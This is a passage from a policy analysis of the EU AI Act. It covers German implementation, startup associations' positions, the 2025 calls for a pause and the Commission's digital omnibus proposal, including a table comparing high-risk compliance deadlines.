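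The AI Act as adopted in 2024 set a deadline of 2 August 2026 for the national sandboxes, and the German bill used the same date. The KI-MIG came into force on 29 July, which left the Bundesnetzagentur four days to open its sandbox. It is unclear whether the agency has done so. According to Glauner, Spain started work on its sandbox in June 2022. A late opening would matter less to German startups if the high-risk duties also start later, as the Commission proposed in its digital omnibus, because the startups would have more time to use a sandbox before those duties apply.

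## The code of practice, delay and the digital omnibus

In the summer of 2025, founders and company leaders asked the EU to pause parts of the AI Act. In November the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems as part of its digital omnibus. No known statement by the Startup-Verband takes a position on a delay, the omnibus or the code of practice for general-purpose models, but the association wrote or signed several texts on related subjects during the same period.

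### What the association put its name to

On 5 February 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris, the Startup-Verband published the *Political Declaration for the AI Action Summit* (2025). It wrote the text with France Digitale, which represents French startups, and the European Startup Network, according to its press release *Deutsch-Französische Vision für Europas KI-Führerschaft* (2025).

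The declaration has four priorities: growth capital, demand for AI, infrastructure and fair competition. The passage closest to the AI Act is a request that the EU speed up harmonised technical standards and make them suitable for small companies. The declaration also calls for "robust enforcement of existing rules" in an environment that encourages innovation. It does not mention the AI Act, the code or a delay. Supporters and opponents of a delay could both ask for faster standards, so the request does not put the association on either side.

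The declaration is more specific about large technology companies. It calls on the EU to bring large language models and major cloud services under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), its competition law for dominant platforms, and to make these companies share data. According to the Lobbyregister, the association had already sent the economics ministry eight pages on such demands in December 2024. On 26 June 2025, days before the first letter on pausing the AI Act, it urged the government and parliament not to let trade talks with the US weaken or delay enforcement of the DMA.

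In its October 2025 comments on the German implementing act, the Startup-Verband asked Germany to make its legislation more adaptable so that lawmakers could react quickly to changes in the technology, but it did not ask for a later start. On 17 November, two days before the Commission presented the omnibus, managing director Christoph Stresing signed France Digitale's joint statement *From Ambition to Action* (2025). The signatories wanted streamlined and consistent digital rules, but no weakening of the Digital Markets Act or the Digital Services Act. They did not mention the AI Act or the omnibus.

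The Startup-Verband's review of the federal government's first year, *1 Jahr Bundesregierung* (2026), does not mention the AI Act, although it is dated 20 April 2026, when the German implementing bill was before parliament and the omnibus was under negotiation in Brussels. The review covers seven policy fields, including finance, public procurement and university spin-offs. Its only reference to AI is praise for an expert commission on competition and AI. In June 2026 the association's AI Act project in the Lobbyregister still contained only two papers, both on implementation in Germany.

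The association belongs to the European Startup Network and Allied for Startups. Allied for Startups commented on the omnibus, but membership alone does not make its positions those of the Startup-Verband.

### What the code asks of model providers

The Commission published the code of practice on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply. Signing is voluntary. Providers that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other providers must show this in another way.

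The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter requires providers to document how they built the model and what it can do, and to give companies that build on it the information they need. The copyright chapter requires providers to have a copyright policy, respect website owners' machine-readable objections when collecting training data, and provide a contact point for complaints. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most powerful models, who must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

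Startups that only build products on other companies' models have no duties under the code, but they can benefit from the documentation it requires. A startup that builds recruitment software on a purchased model needs to know the model's limits to assess the risks of its own product. The startup has to meet the high-risk requirements even if the supplier provides poor documentation.

It is less obvious whether a startup becomes a model provider when it modifies a model, for example by training an openly available one further on German court decisions. Under guidelines that the Commission approved on 18 July 2025, it generally does so only if the further training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Even above the threshold, the startup's duties as a model provider cover only its modification. Morrison Foerster's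 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* criticises the EU for leaving this question to non-binding guidelines. A court could interpret "provider" in the Act differently, and a startup that had relied on the threshold would have little protection.

### Who asked for a pause

Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health company Kry, drafted the founders' letter after Sweden's prime minister had called for a freeze. Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) reported on 30 June that close to 30 industry leaders supported it, including investors and leading figures from the software startups Lovable, Synthesia and Legora and the scooter company Voi. They wanted a pause to allow time for a workable plan for implementing the Act.

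Julia Elf, who co-founded Schildt's new company, argued that large companies could afford lawyers and compliance departments while startups might leave Europe or lose investors. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia warned that member states would interpret and enforce the rules differently without a harmonised baseline. A pause would give governments time to coordinate but would not require them to. The Startup-Verband shared Voica's concern about fragmentation but responded by asking for common interpretations and a central German supervisor.

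A second letter, from the EU AI Champions Initiative, followed on 3 July. Quinn counted 49 signatories in *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act*. According to Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), they included leaders of Airbus, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz, Philips and some AI trade associations. Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) reported that two model developers, France's Mistral and Germany's Black Forest Labs, also joined. None of these reports names the Startup-Verband as a signatory of either letter.

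The second letter demanded a two-year "clock-stop" for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The signatories said companies needed time to implement the rules and lawmakers to simplify them. They also pointed out that the code of practice, due in early May, had still not appeared. That was a fair complaint, but the Commission published the code a week later. Its lateness could then justify a few extra months for model providers, but hardly two years. The high-risk rules, however, depended on technical standards that were still unfinished.

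The Commission initially refused a general grace period, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Some governments were more receptive. In June the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had said that Germany was very open to examining longer deadlines because the standards were late. Poland had proposed considering the legal method the EU had used to postpone its sustainability reporting rules.

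On 9 July, 43 organisations, including the digital rights network EDRi and the consumer federation BEUC, asked the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act. According to Stieffatre's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*, the organisations saw no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work. They argued that even limited changes could weaken fundamental rights, cast doubt on Europe's commitment to them and undermine legal certainty.

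There was little evidence on costs. Sifted cites a study by the KI Bundesverband and the investment firm General Catalyst, which estimated that compliance would cost each startup 200,000 euros a year and take more than 12 months. For a company with eight employees, the annual cost could equal two or three salaries. But both organisations have an interest in lighter rules, and no startup had yet had to comply with the high-risk requirements. The figure also cannot apply to every AI startup, because the duties depend on the risk class.

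Later examples are more concrete but no more representative. KI Bundesverband's *Statement of the German AI Association on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) quotes anonymous interviews from a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. An industrial AI company reported spending heavily on staff and consultants without improving its product, and a small legal technology company faced about a thousand pages of regulatory material. The KI Bundesverband calls these cases representative, but two interviews are not enough to show that.

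### Would more time bring usable standards?

The dispute depends largely on what companies would receive during a delay. A harmonised standard translates a general legal requirement, such as adequate risk management, into detailed technical steps. Authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the corresponding requirement in the Act. Without a standard, a company can still comply, but it has to work out for itself what is sufficient and may have to defend its choice to a supervisor. This puts startups without a legal department at a disadvantage.

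Allied for Startups argues in *AFS' Position on the Digital and AI Omnibus Proposals* that startups cannot comply with requirements that do not yet exist. This overstates the problem, because the Act already contains the requirements but lacks detailed guidance on how to meet them.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish the key standards by the end of 2026, some months after the original deadline for the high-risk uses in Annex III. According to Morrison Foerster, companies report needing at least 12 months to implement a single standard. On those figures, the original timetable was unrealistic for any startup that wanted to rely on the standards.

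This is a good argument for a delay, but only if the standards arrive soon. If they appear in December 2026 and the duties start in December 2027, companies have about a year to prepare. If they slip to the summer of 2027, companies have less than six months and lawmakers will face the same demand again. Unless lawmakers also simplify the duties, a startup that would spend 200,000 euros a year on compliance will still spend that much each year, starting later.

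Later deadlines would also disadvantage people affected by AI systems. A provider of software that ranks job applicants, for example, would not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. Rejected applicants could still rely on discrimination and data protection law, but they would find it harder to show what had gone wrong if the provider had kept few records. The Catholic welfare organisation Deutscher Caritasverband opposes later deadlines in its *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Caritasverbands zum Digital-Omnibus-Vorschlag* because the high-risk rules matter both to the institutions that provide care and to their often vulnerable clients.

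German trade unions made a related objection. DGB's *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Gewerkschaftsbundes zu den Entwürfen der EU-Kommission* supports simplification as a goal but finds that the omnibus would leave existing legal uncertainty in place and could seriously interfere with employees' privacy rights. Uncertainty also disadvantages companies that prepared early, because if the deadline moves, they have already paid for work that their competitors can put off.

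A delay limited to the high-risk duties and tied to a firm schedule for the standards is therefore easier to justify than the blanket two-year pause the company leaders requested. It would still need a final date, because slow work on the standards could otherwise suspend the protections indefinitely.

### What the omnibus would change

The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 follows roughly this approach. It would leave the start of the duties on general-purpose models unchanged and link the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support, such as guidelines. A transition period would begin once the Commission confirmed that this support was available. The proposal also sets latest dates from which the high-risk duties would apply even if the support were still missing.

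| Duties | Date in the 2024 Act | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after confirmation, at the latest 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after confirmation, at the latest 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 |

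The duties can thus be postponed by at most 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I. The flexible start could give startups less time than this. If the Commission confirmed in December 2026 that the standards were ready, the duties for recruitment software would begin in June 2027. Companies would have six months, half the time they say they need for one standard. A confirmation after 2 June 2027 would make no difference to these systems, because the latest possible start date would apply anyway.

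This is why organisations that had wanted more time objected to the mechanism. KI Bundesverband (2025) welcomed the longer deadlines, which it had long demanded. By March 2026 it wanted lawmakers to fix the two latest dates as the starting dates, because companies could not plan around a decision left to the Commission. It also wanted the dates to move automatically if the standards were late, which would bring back some of the uncertainty it was trying to remove.

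Before the proposal, Allied for Startups had called for a realistic timeline. It first praised the proposal's link to standards, but in its fuller position it asks for clear, fixed dates.

Several other changes would reduce paperwork or move responsibilities:

- **Quality management.** The Act lets only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, use a simplified quality management system. The proposal extends this to all small and medium-sized companies. A startup would no longer lose the concession when it hired its tenth employee.
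- **Registration.** Some systems fall into an Annex III field but are not high-risk because, for example, they only do preparatory work. Their providers would still document this assessment but would no longer enter the system in the EU database.
- **AI literacy.** Companies would no longer have to make sure that their staff understand AI well enough. The Commission and member states would encourage training instead.
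- **Sensitive data.** More companies could use data such as ethnic origin to find and correct bias, including in systems that are not high-risk.
- **Supervision.** The EU AI Office would supervise most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A startup that builds on another company's model would generally stay under national supervision.

Some of these changes weaken oversight. A public database entry lets outsiders see which companies have declared their own systems harmless. Without the entry, an authority can still demand the documentation, but it first has to know that the system exists. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee opposed dropping registration, while the KI Bundesverband called the entry pointless because companies would still have to keep the documentation. On AI literacy, the KI Bundesverband's paper welcomes moving the responsibility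 to public bodies but also says lawmakers should keep and clarify the companies' duty.

The proposal also includes an EU-level sandbox, but without the legal effect the Startup-Verband had requested from the German ministry five weeks earlier. Morrison Foerster and the KI Bundesverband both wanted a system that successfully exits a sandbox to be presumed to comply with the Act. The KI Bundesverband also asked for the AI Office to settle disagreements between national supervisors, including those in different member states.

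The European Commission estimates in *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) that its measures could save businesses up to five billion euros in administrative costs. That figure covers the whole digital package, including changes to data protection and cybersecurity rules, so it does not show what an AI startup would save. Morrison Foerster judged the relief on AI modest. France Digitale, the Startup-Verband's partner in the February 2025 call, considered the AI proposal generally beneficial to startups. Allied for Startups regretted the absence of a separate legal category for startups and of a pause on new digital rules.

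Negotiations continued close to the original deadline. By 10 April 2026, both the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament had put forward their own versions (Mittelstandsverbund, *Omnibus zum AI-Act*, 2026). Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, whose signatories include the digital rights groups La Quadrature du Net and Panoptykon, called on the EU to safeguard the Act. On a day of negotiations, the Bavarian government pressed for agreement and warned that the central high-risk rules would otherwise apply from 2 August (Bayerische Staatsregierung, 2026). Bavaria's digital minister recalled that his demand for a moratorium had seemed hopeless a year earlier.

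The later dates in the table come from the Commission's proposal. They could replace the original dates only if Parliament and the Council adopted them, and the two institutions were free to choose others.
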